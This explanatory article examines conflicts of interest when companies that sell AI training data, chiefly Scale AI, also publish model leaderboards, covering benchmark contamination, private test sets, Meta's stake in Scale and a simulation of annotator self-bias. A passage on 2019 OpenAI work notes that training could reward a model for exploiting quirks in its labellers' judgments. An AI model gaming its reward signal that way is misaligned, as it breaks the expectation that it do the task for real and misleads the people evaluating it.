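# Conflicts of interest when companies that sell AI training data also evaluate AI models

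## How sellers of training data came to grade AI models

Developers, the companies that train AI models, buy much of their human-made training data from outside firms known as data suppliers or data-labelling companies. The best known are Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. All three also test finished models and publish rankings of the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete in such rankings, and each has at some point been a customer of at least one company that publishes them. A supplier can have a financial interest in the results even if it tests the models expertly and honestly.

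### What a data supplier sells

The oldest product that training data companies sell is the label, a short description, written by a person, of what a piece of data contains. *Scale AI* (Sawhney, Maini and Burch, 2025), a profile written for investors, traces that company's start to self-driving cars, whose software needed labeled images. A paid worker, called an annotator, draws a box around each object in an image and names it, and the software learns from the labeled images.

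Language models changed what developers wanted from data suppliers. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue a document but is not yet much use as an assistant, so the developer trains it further in a stage called post-training. Most of what suppliers now sell is used in this stage. They sell demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts, written by people for the model to imitate. They also sell preference judgments, in which an annotator reads several answers and picks the best. The developer uses many of these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers annotators will prefer, and then adjusts the language model towards answers the reward model rates highly.

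Rubrics make the annotator's standard explicit. A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the formula that turns one into a training reward:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the model's answer, cₖ one criterion, wₖ its weight and s the score on that criterion. Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for a question about chest pain: 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for plain language. An answer that plainly tells the person to call an ambulance but doesn't ask about medication earns 7 points. Training pushes the model towards answers that earn more, so the doctor's choice of weights shapes its behaviour quite directly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reported that training on rubrics clearly beat training on simple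 numerical ratings.

The newest product is the practice environment, a simulated workplace in which a model can act. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the business for the research organisation Epoch AI, cite, for example, a copy of a spreadsheet program and a software repository with a bug in it. Each task pairs an instruction with a grader, usually an automatic test or another model applying a rubric, and training reinforces what the model did on its better-scoring attempts. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price four or five times, so a developer that forgoes them to save money accepts that its rivals may be training their models on the same material.

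The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

Almost everything on this list can also serve as a test. Barber and Denain name benchmarking as one of the three main uses of an environment, although an employee of one start-up guessed that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. Material made for testing can also be used for training. *Rubricon* (2026) took 1,704 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written rubrics, and randomly assigned 1,204 to training a model and 500 to testing it. *AdvancedIF* (2025) presented both a rubric benchmark and a rubric-based training method. Neither project did anything improper, and holding back part of a dataset for testing is good practice. But the same rubric can be used for training or testing, and whether it works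 as a test depends on who has already seen it. Suppliers cannot always find this out. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard" to say how customers use the environments they buy.

OpenAI researchers encountered this problem early, while working on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They sent Scale AI sets of four passages, and Scale's workers chose the best passage in each set. The researchers agreed with the workers' choices only 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on summaries, compared with the 25 percent expected from random picking. Scale's workers then compared the finished models, but the researchers warned that using the same workers to judge a model trained on their labels "is perilous". A good result would show that the model had learned to please those workers, but not that their judgments captured what the researchers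 wanted, and training would reward the model for exploiting quirks in the labelling. The researchers therefore included samples in the paper for readers to judge.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork to write the demonstrations, make the comparisons and carry out the main evaluations. As a check, it brought in a separate group who had produced none of the training data. This precaution was sensible but partial, because the same two vendors recruited both groups. At this stage, the developer still designed the test and published the result. Suppliers later began publishing their own rankings because the public tests had become less reliable.

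### How the public tests wore out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their scores. Developers quote these scores when they launch a model, and OpenAI also uses them in deciding whether a model is safe to release. Many of the standard benchmarks are public so that anyone can rerun them, but this also makes it easier for test questions, or close copies of them, to get into a model's training data. When that happens, which is known as contamination, the score partly measures memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways it can happen: a developer collecting web text picks up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching notes that discuss the answers; a dataset bought or built for post-training contains benchmark-like questions; or someone deliberately adds test items to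 raise a score.

Coding tests are the best-documented case. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs that OpenAI selected in 2024, and it became a standard benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used one of its models to elicit memorized answers from three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. This could have happened without anyone cheating, because the bugs and their fixes are in public code repositories that AI developers routinely train on. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged others to do the same.

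*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, found the same problem in base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. It tested each model by showing it a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing after it had answered. A test item counted as leaked only if the model then produced the complete question and reference answer, neither of which had been in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in the original. Across 20 benchmarks it had the highest average of four models, 85.2. With no credit for leaked items, its average dropped to 68.6 and it came last, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked problems unaided, but that does not easily account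 for a drop of almost 17 points.

The obvious remedy is a private test set, with questions that the evaluator never publishes. But someone has to write those questions, and OpenAI's experience suggests that this takes a lot of skilled labour. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. It later audited 138 problems that had passed this review but that its models kept failing. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59 percent. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30 percent of the successor's tasks were also broken, withdrew its recommendation, and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation.

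Data suppliers already recruit doctors, lawyers and engineers by the thousand, test them and check their work. One founder, explaining to Barber and Denain why developers buy environments from the big labelling firms, said that "they have the guys". A company that can produce ten thousand expert rubrics for sale can keep a few hundred secret for its own evaluations. These evaluations benefit the public, and it is not obvious who else would have paid for them.

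When a benchmark's questions are private, readers can't rerun them to check the results, as they could with a public benchmark. They have to trust whoever holds the questions, so it matters what else the holder sells. Iterate.ai, for example, sells AI systems to businesses, and in *IBIB* (2026) its staff ranked eleven systems from other firms, some of them competitors. They disclosed this interest and conceded that a private test collection is "unfalsifiable by the reader".

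### A stake and a bias are different things

People in medicine have thought about conflicts of interest for longer than people in AI have. The National Academies' chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as sound research. By this definition, a conflict exists even if the secondary interest never influences anyone's judgment. Pointing one out therefore doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty, although the chapter notes that doctors and researchers sometimes take it as an insult.

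According to the chapter, looking at an evaluator's record or checking its results is not enough, because outsiders can rarely establish motives and people can be influenced without knowing it. Many professional decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on either side. Benchmark design involves such decisions, including which tasks to use, how much weight to give each criterion and which version of a model to run. Readers would not be able to detect a small bias in any of these choices.

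Accountants draw a related distinction between independence of mind and independence in appearance. The code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA (2025), requires auditors to have both. Independence of mind, which auditors also call independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion without influences that compromise judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that judgment had been compromised. A data supplier that grades AI models might have full independence of mind but no independence in appearance.

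The code does not bind AI evaluators, but its list of threats to an accountant's judgment closely fits data suppliers. The most obvious is the self-interest threat, the risk that a financial interest will sway someone's judgment. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, and about 91 percent of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that its benchmarks rank.

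The self-review threat is less familiar and perhaps more important. It arises when someone assesses something that contains their own earlier work. If a supplier wrote a model's legal training data and then tests the model on law, a poor score also reflects badly on the supplier's data. Even if nobody deliberately skews the results, the model may score well because the supplier's experts apply the same idea of a good answer to both the training data and the test. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this, since the model can learn the experts' preferences from the training data alone. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government report, makes the milder point that organisations evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders.

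A familiarity threat comes from long or close relationships. Suppliers work with developers' researchers for years on instructions and examples, and may come to see a model's faults as its makers see them. An intimidation threat comes from pressure, actual or perceived, and here the structure of the market matters more than how any customer behaves. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, describes a business with few buyers and large contracts, in which customers can switch suppliers easily and most already have a contract with a rival. After Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with it. They left because of the change in ownership, not a bad grade, so the episode shows only how easily customers can leave, which suppliers already know. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites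 earlier research in which scholars who depended on industry resources felt such pressure without any explicit censorship.

IESBA also lists a fifth threat, advocacy, which means promoting a client's position until objectivity suffers. It would apply to a supplier that advertises a customer's high score as proof that its own data is good.

### Which way the incentive points

A company that sells training data and also grades models could favor its customers, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how it might do so by building test sets around a client's strengths. But the company also has a reason to make its tests hard, perhaps harder than the work they imitate, because low scores can help it sell data. For example, an accounting benchmark on which the best model fails half the tasks gives developers a reason to buy accounting data, which they would not have if every model scored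 95 percent. Ownership can create another conflict of interest. Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, publishes leaderboards that rank Meta's models alongside those of Meta's competitors.

Concern for reputation works against all of these. The buyers are experts who run their own tests, and they would notice a ranking that made no sense. Surge AI, which justifies its prices by quality, charges from 50 percent more than its competitors to ten times as much, according to Contrary Research. A firm in that position has a lot to lose from a rigged leaderboard. But the restraint depends on whether other people could detect the error, which is harder when the questions are private. Reputation probably rules out crude favouritism, but it does much less to prevent a one-point lean towards one of two models that everyone already believes to be close.

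In a hypothetical case, company D earns 30 percent of its revenue from selling training data to developer X. D also publishes a leaderboard that ranks X against developer Y, which buys nothing from D. The 30 percent figure is on the high side but plausible. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, an eighth of Surge's revenue that year.

Suppose X and Y finish within a point of each other, and D's engineers then find that some graders have been rejecting correct answers, which OpenAI's audits suggest would be quite normal. D has to decide which tasks to repair and which to drop, and several defensible choices would change who ranks first. D has a reason to favour X, whose contract it cannot easily replace, but also a reason to leave X looking weak in any field where it hopes to sell X more data. Y is a potential customer, so D could be tempted to win it over with a good score or alarm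 it with a bad one. D also has a reason to be accurate, because developers who stop trusting the leaderboard will stop caring about their rank. If X ranks first, readers cannot tell whether its model is better, learned its answers from the people who wrote the test, or was favoured in D's decisions about the broken tasks. If Y ranks first, that would not prove D impartial, because D also has reasons to favour Y.

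## Scale AI: the SEAL leaderboards and the Meta investment

Scale AI had been selling labelled data for eight years when it began to publish model rankings. In November 2023 it set up a research group, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL), and on 29 May 2024 it released the group's first four leaderboards. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), the company described itself as a third-party evaluator "trusted by leading AI labs" and said it had funded and developed the leaderboards itself. The developers it ranked were therefore not paying for their grades, but Scale did not say in the announcement which of them were paying it for training data.

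### How the leaderboards worked

The four leaderboards covered coding, instruction following, mathematics and Spanish. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Scale wrote about 1,000 private test items and ran 11 models on them, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. In every test but mathematics, Scale compared models in pairs, giving each pair 50 prompts at a time. Annotators chose the better answer and recorded how much better it was. They worked from written criteria, 16 for Spanish and 12 for instruction following.

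Scale turned these judgments into a ranking with a variant of the Elo rating, a system that converts wins and losses into points. In the standard version, if model A has d more points than model B, the chance that A wins their next comparison is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) reported that in coding, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo Preview scored 1155, its GPT-4o 1144 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 1112. On the standard scale, GPT-4 Turbo Preview's 43-point lead over Gemini means winning about 56 percent of comparisons. Scale declared all three joint first because it could not separate them with 95 percent confidence. Scores were even closer in mathematics, where Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo Preview by 95.19 to 95.10, a difference of roughly one question.

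At least three of the five ranked developers were Scale's customers. Metz (2025) names Google, Meta and OpenAI in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*. OpenAI's models ranked first or tied for first on three of the four leaderboards, but this is weak evidence that Scale favored its customers, because GPT-4 was among the strongest models of its time by most measures. Scale also may not have ranked all of its customers. SiliconANGLE noticed that xAI's Grok models were missing, and xAI was a Scale customer by the following year at the latest.

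### The rules and what they left open

Scale published several rules to protect the rankings, most of them meant to prevent contamination. The basic rule was that Scale would never publish the prompts. But an evaluator can only test a commercial model by sending it the questions, usually through the developer's API, which lets outside software use the model. The developer can log those questions and may have the full set after one round of testing.

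Scale's answer to this was unusually strict. By default, a model could enter a leaderboard only the first time its developer had any model tested on those prompts. Read literally, that gives each developer one entry until the prompts change, which Scale promised would happen several times a year. But for "major launches" where it judged the risk to be low, Scale would test the new model anyway and show the result in grey with a warning. This exception is understandable, because a leaderboard without the latest models would be of little use. However, it lets Scale decide which launches are major, and the developers with major launches tend to be the ones that buy the most data.

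To prevent careless grading, Scale also interviewed its experts, tested them on tasks with known answers and put prompts and ratings through several rounds of review. These measures make a grader less likely to mistake bad code for good, but they do not address the self-review threat. Scale did not commit to keeping training work separate from evaluation, so a well-qualified expert could write training data for a developer and later grade that developer's model.

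The self-interest threat got the least attention. Scale said it planned to have "trusted third party organizations" help review its work, which could have partly addressed the problem, but it named none. It announced no separation between the people who ran the leaderboards and the people who sold data. In the same announcement, it made Scale Evaluation, a platform for testing and improving models, generally available, so the leaderboards also served as advertising for Scale's services.

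Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, supported the launch in a statement. He argued that organisations such as Scale should run private tests because developers have an incentive to game leaderboards. This seems right, though incomplete. A developer grading itself has a more obvious interest in the result than Scale had in 2024, when it was selling to several competing developers.

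### GSM1k, the best case for letting a data company test models

The mathematics leaderboard grew out of a study that a data supplier could run but most academic groups would struggle to afford. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), all at Scale, tried to measure how far contamination had inflated scores on GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They had people write new problems as close to the originals as possible. If a model did well on the old set and worse on the new one, its old score was probably too high.

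The design depends on the two sets being equally hard, and the team put most of its effort into making them so. Annotators saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out every problem on which the two answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained after this stage and 1,375 after a further audit. The team then discarded more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, which left 1,205. Scale paid the annotators about $180,000 in all.

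Several checks suggested that the new problems were a good match for the old ones. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. Another group, given 15 minutes, solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two language models that predated GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

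Not all newer models did so. Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model, had the largest drop, from 43.7 percent to 35.7. Microsoft's Phi-2 lost 6.3 points, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2 and Google's Gemma 7B lost 4.3. The strongest models' scores changed little. GPT-4o lost 0.2 points, and Claude 3 Opus gained 2.2.

The drops depend somewhat on the wording of the prompt. With a different prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost only 2.3 points, although the general pattern across model families remained.

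Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8k test questions, a rough sign that it had seen them. Models that were more likely to do so tended to show larger drops in accuracy. The rank correlation was a modest 0.36, and some badly affected models showed little sign of having memorised the questions. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers might instead have been collecting training data that resembled the benchmark. They did not mention that their employer, Scale AI, makes this kind of data to order.

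Scale published poor results for models from Meta and Google, which were its customers, and from Microsoft, which was one by 2025. These results are the most telling evidence on the question of bias. The customers' most important models did well, which a sceptic could see as favouritism, but so did Anthropic's. The arithmetic problems also had whole-number answers, which left graders little room to favour any company.

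Even on a test with unambiguous answers, the evaluator's choice of method changed which model came first and moved one model's score by almost 13 points. On the SEAL leaderboard, which Scale based on GSM1k, Claude 3 Opus came first with 95.19 and GPT-4o third with 94.85. In the study, GPT-4o scored 92.9 percent and Claude 3 Opus only 82.4. The study used an automatic marker that took the last number in a response and counted it wrong if the model had not followed the format of the examples. This probably explains much of the difference. Both methods are defensible, and nothing suggests that Scale picked either to please anyone.

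Testing commercial models had meant sending the problems to their developers, so the team held back a few finished problems in case the rest leaked. It also promised to publish the full set by June 2025, or earlier if three open models with separate origins reached 95 percent. A promise like this is a decent compromise for private tests in general, since outsiders eventually get to check the questions.

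### Testing for governments

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, chose Scale as the first outside evaluator that could assess models on its behalf, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported. Scale already had a one-year contract with the Department of Defense to work out how to test language models.

Under the published terms, the institute and SEAL would jointly develop tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then volunteer to have Scale test their models, and could choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale AI said this would save governments the expense of building their own testing facilities. It published no financial terms, so it is unclear who would pay for the tests. It is also unclear whether Scale had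 to tell the institute which of the developers it tested were also buying its data.

Letting developers keep bad results private benefits both the developer and the evaluator, since the evaluator's worst findings may never become public. However, the government helped design the tests, which should have made it harder for Scale to tailor them to a customer's strengths.

The institute made its choice four months before Meta invested in Scale. Scale's government work continued after the investment, and in October 2025 Scale AI (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. In a proposal for national security testing, Scale AI called third-party evaluators "the backbone" of a system in which outside firms would build benchmarks, run the tests and report to government agencies. Scale would be an obvious candidate for that work.

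### Meta buys 49 percent

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49 percent stake. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the shares carried no voting rights and that the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left with a few colleagues to run Meta's new "superintelligence" effort but kept his seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

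Right after the Meta deal, Google, Scale's largest customer, wanted to move its key contracts elsewhere, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, about 17 percent of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave. Developers often give a data supplier unpublished data and prototype products to work on, and Reuters' sources said Meta's competitors feared exposing their research plans to a rival.

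OpenAI's reasons for leaving are less clear. Just after the deal, its finance chief said OpenAI would keep working with Scale. Within a week, a spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI was phasing out the work, had started doing so before Meta's investment, and needed more specialised expertise than Scale could offer. By OpenAI's account, Meta's stake did not cause the split, though it may have sped it up.

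Scale's reassurances were about confidentiality, which was also the concern of the customers who left over the deal. Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, promised on Scale's behalf that Meta would get no access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. They said Meta's dealings with Scale would grow, but under the same restrictions as anyone else's. Wang would take no part in daily management, and directors would recuse themselves from conflicts, such as those over competitively sensitive information. Droege told Bloomberg, in *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), that Meta, a customer since 2019, had "no preferential access" to anything. This seems to conflict with *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, another DeepLearning.AI article, which reports that the deal gave Meta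 priority access to Scale's data operations. The two accounts may be describing different kinds of access, since a customer can get priority for annotators without seeing anyone else's files.

Lennon and Levinson did not mention the rankings. A rule that keeps Google's data from Meta is useful to Google, but it does not affect how Scale grades Gemini against Meta's models.

### Why owning part of an evaluator differs from buying from it

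A supplier that only sells to developers wants their next contract, which gives it conflicting incentives, as with the hypothetical company D. When it sells to several competitors, each has a reason to object if the supplier is biased towards another. This offers some protection, although it doesn't make the supplier independent.

Meta's stake changed Scale's incentives. Before the deal, favouring Meta would have risked $150 million a year from Google. Once Google had decided to leave, Scale had much less Google business to lose. Meanwhile, Meta had invested more than 16 times Scale's 2024 revenue, and Wang, one of Scale's directors, had a job building models that Scale ranks. Wang owes Scale a legal duty as a director, and its recusal rule may well keep him out of discussions where his roles conflict. But recusal applies only to particular decisions, such as those about a rival's contract,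 and Meta keeps its stake in Scale while the leaderboard team works.

Meta owns part of Scale, but Scale owns no part of Meta, so Scale gains nothing directly when a Meta model moves up a leaderboard. Scale's staff and other shareholders benefit when the company's value rises, and a ranking that everyone suspects of favoring Meta does little for them. Meta has no votes at Scale, so it cannot simply order a better score. However, it has a large commercial relationship with Scale and employs Scale's former chief executive, who has friends there. Its interest in its models' reputation also probably outweighs anything it would lose on its Scale shares if the leaderboards were discredited.

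Ownership is in one respect the easier conflict for readers to handle, because newspapers covered Meta's purchase heavily, whereas contracts for training data are mostly private. Readers of the 2024 leaderboards had little chance of learning how much each ranked developer was paying Scale, but by 2026 they can at least find out about Meta's purchase, though not necessarily from Scale's leaderboard announcements.

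### SEAL Showdown

Three months after the deal, Scale started a different kind of ranking, SEAL Showdown, which competes with the voting site LMArena. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) argued that existing public leaderboards relied too much on hobbyists. Scale instead drew on people who work through Outlier, its contributor platform, in more than 100 countries and 70 languages. They can use leading models for free in an app called Playground, which occasionally shows them two answers side by side. They can choose the better one or decline to vote. Scale knows each person's country, age, education and profession, so it can report which models suit which groups. Gu told Bloomberg that voting is unpaid (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

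According to Gu, one of Scale's safeguards is to withhold from sale the most recent 60 days of any data resembling what it uses for the rankings. Developers therefore cannot buy the latest votes or conversations like those behind the rankings, but Scale can still sell older ones.

The rule makes it harder to tune a model to this month's questions. But people's preferences for short answers or a particular tone last much longer than 60 days, so a developer that buys older judgments from the same pool of people can still learn what they like. This arguably isn't cheating, since a model that has learned the preferences of a wide range of people may be a better product, but the ranking would still compare developers who had bought the judgments with developers who hadn't. OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem in 2019, when they warned against letting the same workers supply the training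 labels and judge the result.

Gu did not mention Meta's stake in the launch announcement, even under the heading of trust. In December 2025, Scale gave awards to the year's best models, based on Showdown and its other leaderboards. In *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*, Liu (2025) explained how Scale had tallied each model's placings, and noted that it had introduced 15 benchmarks that year and published more than 450 evaluations of over 50 models. He did not mention Meta's stake either.

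Showdown's results give little support to the idea that Scale was favoring Meta, its new shareholder. Gu's launch post named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the leaders among various groups of users. In November 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 came out well below its competitors, which could look like bias because OpenAI had just dropped Scale. Liu called the finding surprising and published a preliminary analysis of whether thinking effort, type of task or evaluation setting might explain it. By May 2026 a later OpenAI model shared first place with three versions of Anthropic's Claude, and none of the top five on the Scale Labs page came from Meta.

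### Where Meta's models have placed

In March 2026 Scale moved SEAL's work into a new research hub, Scale Labs, whose subjects include evaluation, training methods and what Liu described as national-scale safety evaluation. Scale has continued to release tests regularly, including SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark that OpenAI recommended early in 2026 before withdrawing its recommendation over faulty tasks; MCP Atlas, which tests whether a model can work with many software tools; and SWE Atlas, a group of tests on understanding and reorganising large programs.

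Meta's models have had mixed results on the SEAL leaderboards. Muse Spark ranked eighth of 13 entries on the question-answering part of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*. It did much better on SWE-Bench Pro. Wombatech, a small site that compiles benchmark scores, recorded it on 9 June 2026 at 4.1 points behind the leader, GPT-5.4, and about three points ahead of the best Claude model.

| Scale's test | Date | Meta's model | Leader | Source |
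|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | May 2024, before the investment | Llama 3 70B Instruct, 85.55 | GPT-4o, 88.57 | SiliconANGLE |
| SWE Atlas, codebase questions | 2026 | Muse Spark, 24.2 | GPT-5.5, 45.43 | Scale Labs |
| Showdown | May 2026 | None in the top five | Claude Opus 4.6, 1070.56 | Scale Labs |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | June 2026 | Muse Spark, 55.0 | GPT-5.4, 59.1 | Wombatech |

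Nobody has shown that Scale skewed a SEAL ranking for Meta or any customer. No internal message, former employee's account, independent rerun with different results, or similar evidence has appeared. A simulation prompted by SEAL models how a supplier might tilt a ranking, but it cannot establish that Scale did so.

The SWE-Bench Pro result comes closest to being suspicious. Scale's benchmark put Muse Spark above the best Claude model it listed. *Life After Llama*, also from DeepLearning.AI, gives scores from a separate coding index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Muse Spark got 47 and one of Anthropic's mid-sized models got 51. But the two measure different things, and a model can easily be better at one kind of coding than another. Scale's own SWE Atlas also put Muse Spark below Claude, which is evidence against favouritism towards Meta.

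Outsiders can check some of Scale's results by running the tests themselves. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and the Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it ran the benchmark with the same set-up for every model. Outsiders cannot run the tests that Scale keeps private.

### Muse Spark 1.1 and Humanity's Last Exam

A month later, Meta used one of those private tests to argue that its new model was safe to release. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, relies partly on FORTRESS, a Scale benchmark that measures whether people can talk a model into helping with something dangerous. Scale ran the private portion of the test. Muse Spark 1.1 had the lowest risk score of the models Meta compared, at 12.3 percent, against 16.3 for GPT-5.5, 18.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also refused harmless requests less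 often than GPT-5.5 or Claude.

Meta put this result under the heading "Third-Party Red Teaming" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Its summary cited "independent third-party assessments" and said they confirmed Meta's own conclusion about the model's resistance to misuse. The passages on FORTRESS do not mention that Meta owns 49 percent of Scale. A reader who took "independent" in its ordinary sense would have been misled, although Scale may have run the test impeccably and Meta's in-house tests supported the same conclusion.

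Elsewhere in the report, Meta also took its own SWE-Bench Pro score from Scale's leaderboard but used competitors' self-reported scores. Meta and Scale together adapted 23 SWE-Bench Pro tasks to test whether a coding model warns its user about hidden risks. Muse Spark 1.1 came first with 35.3 percent to Claude's 26.3 percent, though Meta acknowledged that the margins of error overlapped substantially because there were so few tasks.

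The report also includes the better-known Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that Scale created with the Center for AI Safety while Wang was still Scale's chief executive. The complaint about Meta's use of it in July 2026 was that Meta was promoting its model with a test from its AI chief's former company. The connection is real, and Meta would have lost nothing by disclosing it. But this objection is weaker than the one about FORTRESS, because Meta ran the test itself, with an OpenAI model as the judge, rather than having Scale run it. The questions are also public, so Wang's history with Scale gave Meta little that competitors could not download.

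Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, also tested Muse Spark 1.1, using access that Meta gave it before release. Its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 45 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 46 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44 for GPT-5.5. The model does score about as well as its main competitors on this test.

It does so despite being a weaker model overall, as Muse Spark 1.1 was five points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the firm's general index. Meta's model may be good at science, since it also came third of all the models that Artificial Analysis had tested on a scientific programming benchmark. Or Meta may have trained it on material that resembles the exam. An independent score on public questions can show that Meta did not inflate its number, but it cannot distinguish between these two explanations, and the same is true for every other developer on the list.

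## A simulation of two data suppliers that judge their own customers

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini asked whether a data supplier could tilt a ranking towards its customers without anyone intending it. Their main example was Scale's SEAL leaderboards. They did not accuse Scale of skewing anything, and they noted under their diagram of the problem that they saw no such effect in the SEAL rankings of the time. Maini had his own tie to the business because he worked for DatologyAI, which curates training data.

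### How bias can arise in good faith

They suggested that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their financial ties to the developers they rank, and compared it to the internal walls that financial firms must keep between business lines. They did not say what the statement should contain. Readers would need to know which developers are customers, how much each one pays, and for what kind of data.

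Bansal and Maini describe two ways an honest supplier could end up favouring its customers, even if nobody cared about money.

One is prompt overlap, where a supplier's test questions resemble the questions in the training data it sells. A developer that buys the data has then, in effect, practised for the test. Bansal and Maini point out that developers have trained on conversations from the voting site LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, to raise their scores there.

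The other is annotator overlap, a case of the self-review threat in which the same people write training answers and grade test answers. Suppose an annotator has spent months writing short answers that end with a caveat, and has come to think good answers look like this. A model trained on her work will write the same way. When she later compares its answers with another model's, she may prefer them because they look right to her, even if she doesn't know which model wrote which. A supplier can search its test set for near copies of questions it has sold, but it has no similar way to search for a shared idea of what makes an answer good, so this problem is harder to find.

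### The experiment

Bansal and Maini simulated what they considered the mildest form of annotator overlap, in which the training data contains no information about the test. OpenAI's GPT-4o stood in for the annotators of one company and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for those of another. The two models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, so Bansal and Maini treated the workforces as about equally competent.

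GPT-4o and Claude each answered the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of Mistral, a small open model, on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then answered 805 queries from AlpacaEval, a public test set, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had answered better.

| Judge | Votes for the GPT-trained model | Votes for the Claude-trained model | Simulated Elo ratings |
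|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.68%) | 396 (49.32%) | 1003 and 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.10%) | 489 (60.90%) | 959 and 1040 |

To measure self-bias, they compared the votes a model got from its own judge, the one whose answers it had learned from, with the votes it got from the other judge:

self-bias = 100 × (own judge's votes − other judge's votes) / (own judge's votes + other judge's votes)

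For GPT-4o: 100 × (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 100 × 93 / 721 = 12.90 percent

For Claude: 100 × (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 100 × 93 / 885 = 10.51 percent

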